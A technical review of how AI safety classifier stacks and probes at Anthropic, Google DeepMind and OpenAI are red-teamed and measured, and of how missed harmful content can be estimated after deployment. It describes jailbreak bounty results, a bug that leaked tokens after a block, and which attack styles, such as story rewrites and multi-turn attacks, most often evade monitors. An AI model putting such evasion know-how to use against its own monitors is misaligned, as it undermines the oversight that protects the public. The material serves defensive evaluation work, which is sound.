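
### Anthropic's first bounty program

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic text. They first wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and responses for each category, which the researchers varied by translating and rewording. They also added a pool of ordinary harmless text. The first system's constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

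To test the stack, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program run by the company HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer nearly every harmful question in a subject. The test used ten questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model's answer. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

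Treating each participant as one independent trial gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would find a universal jailbreak. The bound isn't very informative, because a participant counted as active after sending only 15 queries and being blocked three times. It also applies to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it as it was.

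The program found a fault that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged the response. The program also showed weaknesses in the grading. Many of the most successful reports scored well because the responses were very long or the question had lost much of its harmful meaning.

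Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the prompts from the program and measured how often they succeeded against different versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with ordinary safety training | 14% |
| Model and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Model, prompt classifier and response classifier | 0.5% |

These figures separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. If adding a classifier never turns a failed attack into a successful one, the prompt classifier let through about 14% of the attacks that would have worked without it (2 of every 14). The response classifier let through a quarter of the rest, so the two together let through about 3.6% of the attacks that would have worked with neither. That quarter covers only attacks that had already got past the prompt classifier, so it isn't the response classifier's miss rate on all harmful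 responses.

### The automated test of a second stack

Sharma and colleagues built a more practical stack, with smaller classifiers, to guard against chemical weapons misuse. They chose its two thresholds together, picking the pair that caught the most attacks in a collection of jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms within set limits on two public datasets. These were WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a set of prompts that models tend to refuse unnecessarily.

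The developers tested the stack on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used kinds of rewriting absent from the training data. The guarded model stopped 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts were a held-out part of the larger collection, but the developers don't say whether they also excluded them when choosing thresholds. If they didn't, the bias is probably small, because they set only two numbers and the limits on false alarms narrowed the choice.

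A bigger source of uncertainty is that all the attempts in the collection targeted the same ten questions. The researchers' 95% interval treats the attempts as independent, which gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way. If results for the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the 5,681 attempts would be equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the margin would be about 4.3 points. (The correlation is invented.)

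They also checked whether the response classifier stopped responses early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases the text a user would have received before the block was already harmful. Counting these late blocks as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

False alarms varied greatly across test sets. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

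### Choosing test items by a classifier's verdict

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor meant to use less compute: probes, small separate classifiers, and copies of the protected model with only the last layers retrained. All three classified prompts, not responses. The researchers trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They needed no calibration set because they compared areas under the curve instead of results at one threshold.

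About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were rewritten versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, some using kinds of rewriting absent from training. Another 2,500 came from Anthropic's red-teaming program. The researchers included a red-team prompt if the earlier stack's response classifier judged the model's response harmful.

This selection method excludes prompts whose harmful responses the response classifier missed. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 prompts produce harmful responses, and the response classifier flags 900 of them. A new prompt classifier misses 45 of those 900 and 50 of the other 100, which are harder. The test includes only the 900, so it gives a miss rate of 5%, while the real rate is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%.

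The error is worse for a stack containing both classifiers. If a flag from either blocks the exchange, the stack misses the 50 exchanges (5%) that both miss. None of those 50 can appear in the test, so the measured miss rate would be zero. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues didn't test a stack that included the response classifier, which limits the problem in their study. But they trained their monitors on an early version of the synthetic data used for the previous stack, so the monitors may miss some of the same exchanges as that stack.

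The response classifier's false alarms cause the opposite error. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless response, the prompt joins the harmful test set, and a monitor that correctly releases the prompt is counted as missing a harmful one. A developer could reduce both errors by having people label a random sample of the exchanges, including some that the response classifier released.

The study also shows why test data should differ from training data. When models with only one retrained layer did as well on the test set as fully retrained models, they still had much higher errors on prompts like those in training. Developers choosing between them with a validation set from the training source would therefore have favoured the fully retrained models, even though these did no better on the test set.

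### How a cascade can beat its best layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also built cascades, using each low-compute monitor as the first layer and their strongest classifier as the second. With the best first layers, the cascades performed about as well as the strongest classifier alone, and sometimes slightly better, using less than a tenth of its compute. The occasional improvement seems odd, because the first layer can only release items that the second might have flagged.

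The explanation is that the first layer can remove more false alarms than correct flags, which allows a lower threshold for the second layer. Take a test with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts (again, the numbers are invented):

| Setup | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier, higher threshold | 100 | 900 |
| Strong classifier, lower threshold | 200 | 940 |
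| Cascade, lower threshold for the strong classifier | 100 | 930 |

At the lower threshold, the strong classifier would have flagged 200 harmless prompts and 940 harmful ones. The lightweight layer let through 100 of those harmless prompts but only ten of the harmful ones. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, the cascade misses 7% of harmful prompts, compared with 10% for the strong classifier alone.

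This advantage depends on the prompts in the test set. If someone finds wording that the lightweight layer confidently classifies as safe, the strong classifier never runs on it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point this out and note that nobody had attacked their monitors directly. The red-team prompts in their test set came from people attacking a different stack on a different model.

### The 2026 stack

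Anthropic's newer stack, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. As mentioned earlier, its probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the stack adds their raw scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The guard model is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows which data the researchers used at each stage of the three studies:

| Stage | Sharma and colleagues, chemical-weapons stack | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, probe experiments |
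|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Synthetic prompts and responses, plus harmless text | About 70,000 synthetic prompts | Synthetic exchanges, about a quarter of them for the probe |
| Fusion | Fixed rule: either classifier can block | Fixed rule: the second layer makes the final decision | Weights chosen on the test exchanges |
| Thresholds | Jailbreak attempts, WildChat and OR-Bench | No single threshold | WildChat |
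| Harmful test data | 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts | About 4,000 generated prompts and 2,500 from red-teamers | About 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers |

In the probe experiments, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They did the same for the earlier systems they compared, but they don't explain how they set the final system's thresholds. A single classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. If Anthropic had been willing to refuse 0.1% of real traffic, it could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks.

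The researchers split their red-team data by author, so the roughly 7,000 test exchanges came only from people whose exchanges they had never used to train a classifier. They used a language model to grade whether each response was harmful. The best probe, which used activations from every layer of the protected model, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Converting this to a miss rate would require knowing how many of the exchanges contained harmful responses.

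The researchers chose the fusion weights using the test exchanges, which probably did little harm because equal weights did nearly as well. They also used the test exchanges to compare training methods, numbers of model layers for the probe to read, and numbers of tokens to average over. They used a 16-token window for the probe, which worked best. Because of these comparisons, the 1.4% figure is probably a little too low.

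The result for the test exchanges doesn't directly apply to the deployed stack, because the probe in those experiments read activations from Claude Sonnet 4. The final stack needed a probe for Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers don't report its results on the 7,000 exchanges. They tested the final system with a new red-teaming campaign, so their earlier design choices couldn't have been fitted to the data it produced.

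Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also measured false alarms in a shadow deployment, in which the stack scores real traffic without blocking anything. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. A fairer comparison is with Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, a much smaller improvement. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

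### What chance could explain in the red-team results

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons and counted high-risk vulnerabilities. The researchers define these as methods that get answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the red-teamers sent.

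With so few findings, these rates are uncertain. If findings occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The upper end of a 95% interval is then the expected number of findings at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. For one finding, this means solving

e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.025

which gives *m* = 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives an upper limit of 28 findings per million. The lower limit comes from the same calculation for counts at least as high as the observed one.

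| Stack | Findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The final system and the cascade of guard models had six findings between them, and the final system received 26% of their combined queries. If both had the same rate of findings per query, the final system would have at most one of the six findings 51% of the time. The data are therefore almost no evidence that adding the probe made the stack harder to break.

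The same calculation for the final system and the oldest one gives 15%, so chance could explain that difference too. The final system's rate could be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the oldest system's to 1.8 times as high. Comparing the cascade of guard models with the oldest system gives 11%.

The three newer systems differ from the oldest by more than chance would easily explain only when their results are combined. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better, and it comes from a grouping chosen after seeing the results.

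A longer campaign could have answered the question for the final system. If red-teamers had sent it 695,000 queries, as many as the oldest system received, and found four vulnerabilities, the probability of finding so few by chance would have been about 2.5%.

The uncertainty is larger than these calculations show. One person may submit several variations of the same method, so findings aren't independent. The protected models and the test conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two newest systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their scoring rubrics, and stopped charging queries against a fixed credit. Some of these changes would increase the number of findings per query, and others would reduce it.

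Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report how long each finding took. The only finding for the final system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest finding for any other system. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time from the same distribution. The researchers treat the rate per query as the main measure because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

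Results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty program, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of guard models in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally do better against it than the attacks in a fixed test set.

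Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this work but don't report its results separately.

### Why a discovery rate is not a miss rate

The figure of one finding in 198,000 queries counts methods, so it isn't the rate at which the stack missed individual harmful items. A method that gets five of the eight questions answered doesn't count as a finding, even though the stack has missed at least five harmful responses.

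The denominator is also different. It includes every query from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Many of those queries would have been harmless, or would have led the model to refuse. Suppose only 2,000 of the 198,000 queries produced a harmful response, and the stack missed 200 of them. The miss rate would be 10%, but the discovery rate would still be one in 198,000 if only one method met the standard. (The 2,000 and 200 are invented.)

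The discovery rate also depends on how participants work. The final system received its 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. If participants had used software to double the number of queries with minor variations and found nothing more, the discovery rate would have halved even though the stack was the same.

The discovery rate also doesn't measure how often a jailbreak will work again once someone has found it. A reliable jailbreak might succeed on nearly every later attempt. The rate is therefore closer to a measure of the effort needed to find a serious weakness than of the harm that gets through afterwards. It is useful for comparing systems if the testers, questions and rules stay the same.

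### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues give much more detail about what individual layers miss. Their probes screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests, and led to monitors that Google now uses in production. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, used a validation set to choose thresholds and random starting points, and tested on prompts that were in neither set.

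They also deliberately made the test data differ from the validation data. None of the ordinary prompts in the validation set involved coding, but all of those in the test set did. Very long prompts and known jailbreaks appeared only in the test set. The test therefore gives a better idea of how the stack handles new kinds of traffic than a random split would.

The researchers checked whether the harmful requests hidden in the very long attacks had also appeared in the short training prompts. They removed the 1,711 of 2,147 attacks (80%) with such overlap, leaving 436 for a test on unseen requests. The published miss rates for almost every classifier are exact multiples of 1 in 231, which suggests that the final results are based on only 231 of those 436 attacks.

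One of the alternative probes had a weaker test because its design drew on some of the long-prompt data otherwise reserved for testing. The researchers designed new kinds of probe with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and the score included results on that data. They later retrained the resulting probes on the standard training data, but the designs had already benefited from the test data. They argue that the effect was small because the designs also worked well on another model and other data.

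The main results give separate miss rates for the selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

| Harmful test prompts | Missed by the probe | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plain attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

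The probe and the judge have different strengths, so combining them could help considerably. But Kramár and colleagues report only a weighted total of false alarms and misses for the cascade, and its miss rate for each kind of attack can't be calculated from the table. If the range of scores that the probe escalates includes its usual threshold, the cascade could miss anywhere from 0% to 63% of the attacks rewritten as stories. The researchers have the probe's scores and the judge's verdicts for the same prompts, so they could calculate these miss rates without running either layer again.

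A weighted total can also hide a large change in misses. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses fivefold after seeing very high miss rates. With the original weight, the selected probe missed 16.7% of short attacks and 69.6% of those rewritten as stories. Its false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts was 0.2%, compared with 0.7% under the higher weight. Neither weight is wrong, but the total alone doesn't show which tradeoff a cascade makes.

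The researchers plotted results for a range of thresholds on the test data and picked the best cascade. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. Selecting on the test data probably introduced only a small bias, but the cascade's measured advantage is also small.

### What the uncertainty ranges cover

Kramár and colleagues give 95% intervals for their weighted errors, but the intervals for the probes and the judge measure different kinds of variation. The interval for a probe estimates how much the result would change if they trained another 100 versions from new random starting points and again picked the best. It leaves out the variation due to which prompts happened to be in the test, which is the only kind the judge's interval includes.

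The omission matters for small test sets. If the probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks, which matches the published 3.0%, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 1.2% to 6.1%. The test set for known jailbreaks has 17,108 prompts, but the researchers made these by applying a list of known methods to at most 918 original requests, so the prompts are far from independent.

The researchers calculate the cascade's interval from the other two by treating its error as an average of the two layers' errors, weighted by the share of prompts each layer decides. This calculation treats the escalated prompts as typical, but they are the ones on which the probe was unsure, so the judge's error on them may be much higher than its average.

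The published evaluations differ in whether they give results for single layers or for the whole stack:

| Evaluation | Single layers | Whole stack | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical-weapons stack | Detection rates at fixed limits on false alarms | 95% of held-out attempts stopped, including by the model itself | 95% intervals that treat attempts as independent |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Area under the curve | Area under the curve | Differences between training runs |
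| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, final system | Attack success rates for an earlier probe and for its guard model | One finding in 198,000 queries; 0.05% of traffic flagged | None reported for the findings |
| Kramár and colleagues | Miss rates for each kind of attack | One weighted error | 95% intervals of two different kinds |

The two evaluations closest to production, in the last two rows, don't report a miss rate for the whole stack, which is the share of harmful prompts or responses it lets through. The Google evaluation reports how often the probe misses a particular kind of attack, and the Anthropic evaluation reports how many serious weaknesses people found in the final system.

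### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI uses a similar cascade for biology. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, its first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether a text is about biology. A more compute-intensive classifier then runs only on the texts flagged as biology. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content from the start.

Developers can easily overestimate a stack's recall by testing its topic filter on ordinary texts about the topic instead of harmful ones. Suppose the first tier recognises 98% of ordinary biology texts but only 90% of harmful ones, because people seeking harmful information often disguise the subject. The second tier flags 85% of the harmful texts it receives. (These figures are invented and don't describe OpenAI's system.) Multiplying 98% by 85% gives an estimated recall of 83%, but the stack catches only 0.90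 × 0.85 = 76.5% of harmful texts, so it misses 23.5% instead of 17%. To measure the stack correctly, a developer has to run the first tier on harmful texts, including disguised ones, and count every text it fails to pass on as a miss.

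## How are misses found after deployment, and when must the stack be retested?

Once a stack is in use, its false alarms are much easier to find than its misses. Users complain about refusals, and reviewers can read whatever the stack flagged. A missed exchange sits among millions of harmless ones that nobody reads. To estimate the miss rate on real traffic, a developer needs people to read a sample of what the stack released. Harmful exchanges are so rare that the estimate depends heavily on how the developer picks the sample.

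### When reviewers read only flagged items

Suppose a stack handles 10 million exchanges in a month, 1,000 of them harmful. It flags 900 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, and reviewers read all 10,900. As with test prompts chosen by a classifier's verdict, the records contain only harmful exchanges that the stack flagged, so the recorded recall is 100%, although the stack missed 100. If it had flagged only 300 of the harmful exchanges, the recorded recall would still have been 100%. (The numbers are invented.)

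Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination, as when doctors mostly take biopsies from patients whose scans looked abnormal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations, 26% of which had verification bias that the investigators hadn't recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

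Online platforms also have difficulty measuring what their filters miss. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had detected over 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what it missed, since the rate covers only removed content.

High precision can also give false confidence. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. A shadow deployment like Anthropic's also doesn't measure how much harmful content the stack would let through, only how much traffic it would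 flag.

### Correcting recall with a random audit

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of released items as well, and to scale up what they find. Begg and Greenes proposed the calculation for medical tests. For a stack, it is

recall = *N*_f *h*_f / ( *N*_f *h*_f + *N*_r *h*_r )

where *N*_f and *N*_r are the numbers of flagged and released items, and *h*_f and *h*_r are the shares that reviewers found harmful among those they read in each group.

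*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying these rates to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan caught only 57%.

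The correction assumes that nothing except the test result affected which items were reviewed. A random audit meets this condition by design, but a collection of user complaints doesn't, because people complain about some kinds of harm more than others. If the developer chose items for review using several layers' results, the calculation has to treat each combination of results separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to do this for three screening tests.

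Even with a proper audit, the corrected recall depends on very few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

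They also ran 2,000 simulations of a screening study with 5,000 participants, about 10% of whom had the definitive examination. The true AUROC was 0.750, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860 even without the most extreme 5%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Examining more people didn't necessarily help. When 60% of participants had the examination but almost none of those examined had low test scores, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

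### Elusion tests

Lawyers audit discarded material in a similar way. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests, and software or search terms discard most of a large collection before anyone reads it. In an elusion test, lawyers review a random sample of the discarded documents. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that elusion tests have become popular partly because estimating recall directly requires reviewing too many documents when relevant ones are rare.

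In a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, a court-appointed official supervised such a test. According to the decision published by FindLaw, Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the discarded set would contain about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. Recall can't be calculated without knowing how many relevant documents the company had already found. With 490 missing, recall would be about 50% if it had found 500, and 99% if it had found 50,000.

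For this reason, a stack can have a low elusion rate but a high miss rate. In the example of 10 million exchanges, about 0.001% of what the stack releases is harmful. But even a stack that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.01%, because that is the share of all exchanges that are harmful.

The sample also has to come from everything that was released. Sidley, a law firm, notes that the discarded set in the patent dispute included documents that matched the search terms but that reviewers had judged irrelevant. For a cascade, the corresponding set includes exchanges released by the probe or the guard model and any that a person cleared after a flag. The flagged group needs checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already accepted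 or rejected. If 100 of the stack's 900 confirmed catches were really harmless, the harmful total would fall from 1,000 to 900, and recall would be 800 of 900, or 89%, instead of 90%. The error would be larger if reviewers had also wrongly cleared many harmful items.

### Where to look for misses

A simple random audit of the 10 million exchanges would be nearly useless for estimating the stack's true recall of 90%. The stack released about 9,989,000 exchanges, including 100 misses, so an audit of 10,000 would find 0.1 misses on average, and about 90% of such audits would find none. By the zero-miss bound, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 3,000 misses, which would mean a recall of only 23%. Finding one miss would give an estimate of about 1,000 misses and a recall of 47%.

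The developer can do better by auditing exchanges that nearly triggered the stack. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of released exchanges, about 100,000, contain 80 of the 100 misses. An audit of 10,000 of these would find eight on average. From those eight, the developer would estimate about 80 misses in this group, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 160. That would be good evidence that the stack missed at least 4% of harmful exchanges.

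The other 99% of released exchanges contain only 20 misses among almost 9.9 million items, so an audit of 10,000 would have a 2% chance of finding one. If it found none, auditors still could not rule out nearly 3,000 misses in this group. If it found one, that miss would count as 989, raising the estimated total from 80 to more than 1,000. The estimate would be correct on average over many audits but wrong in almost every individual audit. Lowering the upper limit for this group to 100 misses would require auditing about 296,000 exchanges and finding no misses.

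An audit that uses scores is therefore good at finding misses but poor at showing that few remain. It is worst at finding misses that every layer confidently scored as harmless. Ranking the exchanges with a different model, such as a large judge too slow to run on live traffic, can help.

### How platforms sample what they missed

Meta publishes the prevalence of banned content on Facebook and Instagram, meaning its share of all content views. Reviewers label samples of views, with more samples from places where violations are common. For rare violations such as terrorist propaganda, the samples contain too few violations for an estimate, so Meta reports only an upper limit. The measure covers parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views, but excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Similarly, if an AI developer can't read some customers' exchanges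 for privacy reasons, its estimated miss rate won't cover those customers.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, explain how to calculate recall from prevalence. They built a keyword filter for 1.7 million public comments, about 100,000 of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic. An audit that estimated this figure to within a fifth of its value would place the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

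Sorting the released comments by another classifier's score can reduce the number of labels needed. The sorted comments are divided into groups of equal size, and people label a small pilot sample from each group. They then label more comments from the groups where the results were mixed. With good settings, this halved the number of labels compared with random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still label a random sample from every group.

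Pinterest uses a continuous version. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a chance of selection that rises with its risk score and the number of times people viewed it. In a safety stack each exchange normally has one reader, so the views drop out and the weight is

*w* = *s*^γ + ε

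where *s* is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. Each sampled item then counts as one divided by its selection probability. A miss with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 misses, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000.

For three kinds of banned content, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. But favouring high risk scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score itself (γ = 1) made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring it. Using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate. Making the score much less accurate widened the interval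 by 63% but hardly changed the average estimate. The audit can therefore remain accurate on average, though less precise, when the model that chooses the sample gets worse.

### Language models as auditors

Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label the sampled items, which costs about 95% less than human review and can process over a million items a day. At that speed, a grader could read all 10 million exchanges in the example in about ten days. Meta also says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence.

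The trouble is that a grader with a tiny false-positive rate still makes more mistakes than there are misses. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it will mark about 10,000 of them, alongside at most 100 real misses. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share that a grader marks as harmful gives a correction:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the grader's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Among the highest-scoring 1% of released exchanges, 0.08% are misses. A grader with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1% would mark 0.172% of them, and the correction would give back 0.08%. But if *f* were really 0.15% and the developer still used 0.1%, the corrected share would be 0.136%, or 70% too high.

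People can check every exchange the grader marks, which removes its false positives. In the example, they would read about 10,000 exchanges and find 90 of the 100 misses if the grader's recall was 90%. The grader then works like an extra layer after release, and nobody has counted the misses it shares with the stack. Human reviewers overlook misses too. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier study of document review in which people found 59% of relevant documents on average. If reviewers in a safety audit recognised 60% of the misses they read, an audit with eight misses in its sample would report about five.

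Dobi and colleagues check their grader against human reviewers on a random part of each day's sample. Grading errors usually push up the estimated prevalence of rare violations, so when the estimate rises suddenly, they relabel the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts before treating the rise as real.

### Estimating the misses that no layer caught

If two layers run on the same traffic, the overlap between their catches gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They tag the fish in one catch, return them to the lake, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

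Suppose layer A catches 80 harmful exchanges, layer B catches 60, and 48 of these are the same. A therefore caught 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If A also catches 80% of all harmful exchanges, its 80 catches imply a total of 100. In general,

total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

The two layers caught 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different exchanges, so both missed 8.

The estimate is too low if the layers tend to miss the same things. A caught 32 of the exchanges that B missed. If that was 80% of them, the same share as A caught of B's catches, both layers missed 8. But if those exchanges were harder for A too, A might have caught only 57% of them, which means both layers missed 24. The total would then be 116 and the stack's miss rate 21%, not 8%. The developer would see the same three counts (80, 60 and 48) in both cases, so they can't tell from the counts which miss rate is right.

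Yang's test of monitors for AI agents shows how large the error in a capture-recapture estimate can be, because the true number of harmful actions was known. Two of the language-model judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, including 29 that both missed. From their catches alone, capture-recapture would have estimated about 2 joint misses. For the rule layer and one of those judges, whose misses overlapped much less, it would have estimated 8 joint misses when the real number was 7.

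The method also fails if one layer runs only on what another escalates. In a cascade, the probe has already caught everything the guard model catches, so the formula always estimates a total equal to the probe's catches, with no joint misses. To use the method, the developer has to run the guard model on a random sample of all traffic, including what the probe would have released. People also have to confirm that the flagged exchanges are harmful, because false alarms would distort the counts. Most layers' misses are positively correlated, so the result is best read as a rough minimum.

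### Why a model update can break a threshold

Audits take weeks, but a stack's error rates can change as soon as a developer updates the model it protects. The same text then produces different activations, so a probe's scores change. In the comparisons by Shire and Kim described earlier, this raised one probe's false-positive rate from about 1% to 15%, while AUROC barely changed.

In ten of the 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. The probes also caught more harmful prompts in those ten, because scores had risen for both harmless and harmful prompts. An operator would quickly notice the rise in false positives from the refusals.

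In the remaining failure, which followed an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, the probe flagged fewer prompts rather than more. It flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts as before, but its detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Users would have seen fewer refusals, which could look like an improvement. If this probe were the first layer of a cascade and used the same threshold for escalation, the cascade would miss at least 63.5% of harmful prompts, however accurate the guard model was.

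One case can't show how often updates cause this kind of failure. Shire and Kim tested single probes rather than stacks, and only on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the failures followed updates that turned a base model into a chat model, but the prompt format also differed between those comparisons and the others, so the type of update may not be the reason.

Small updates can also raise the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned one model on three collections of text. After only 25 training steps on one collection of safety data, the false-positive rate at one depth in the model was 21 times its target. Training for longer didn't make the error worse. After 25 steps on general instructions, the highest rate was 1.6 times the target.

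### Checking and resetting a threshold without new labels

A developer can detect most of these failures with the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. Shire and Kim's check works as follows:

1. Run the stored prompts through the old and new models, and record the probe's scores.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each model.
3. Treat both sets of scores as bell curves, and calculate what share of each lies above the threshold.
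4. Raise an alarm if the share has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

Suppose the old scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which about 1% of them exceed. If the curve for the new scores has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, about 4.8% of it lies above the threshold, which triggers the alarm.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, data set and depth in the model. It detected 91.8% of failures, meaning cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well, at 93.6% and 88.6%. A check based on changes in AUROC detected only 1.9% of the failures. A general test for any change in the scores detected 96.6%, but raised false alarms in nearly half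 of the other cases.

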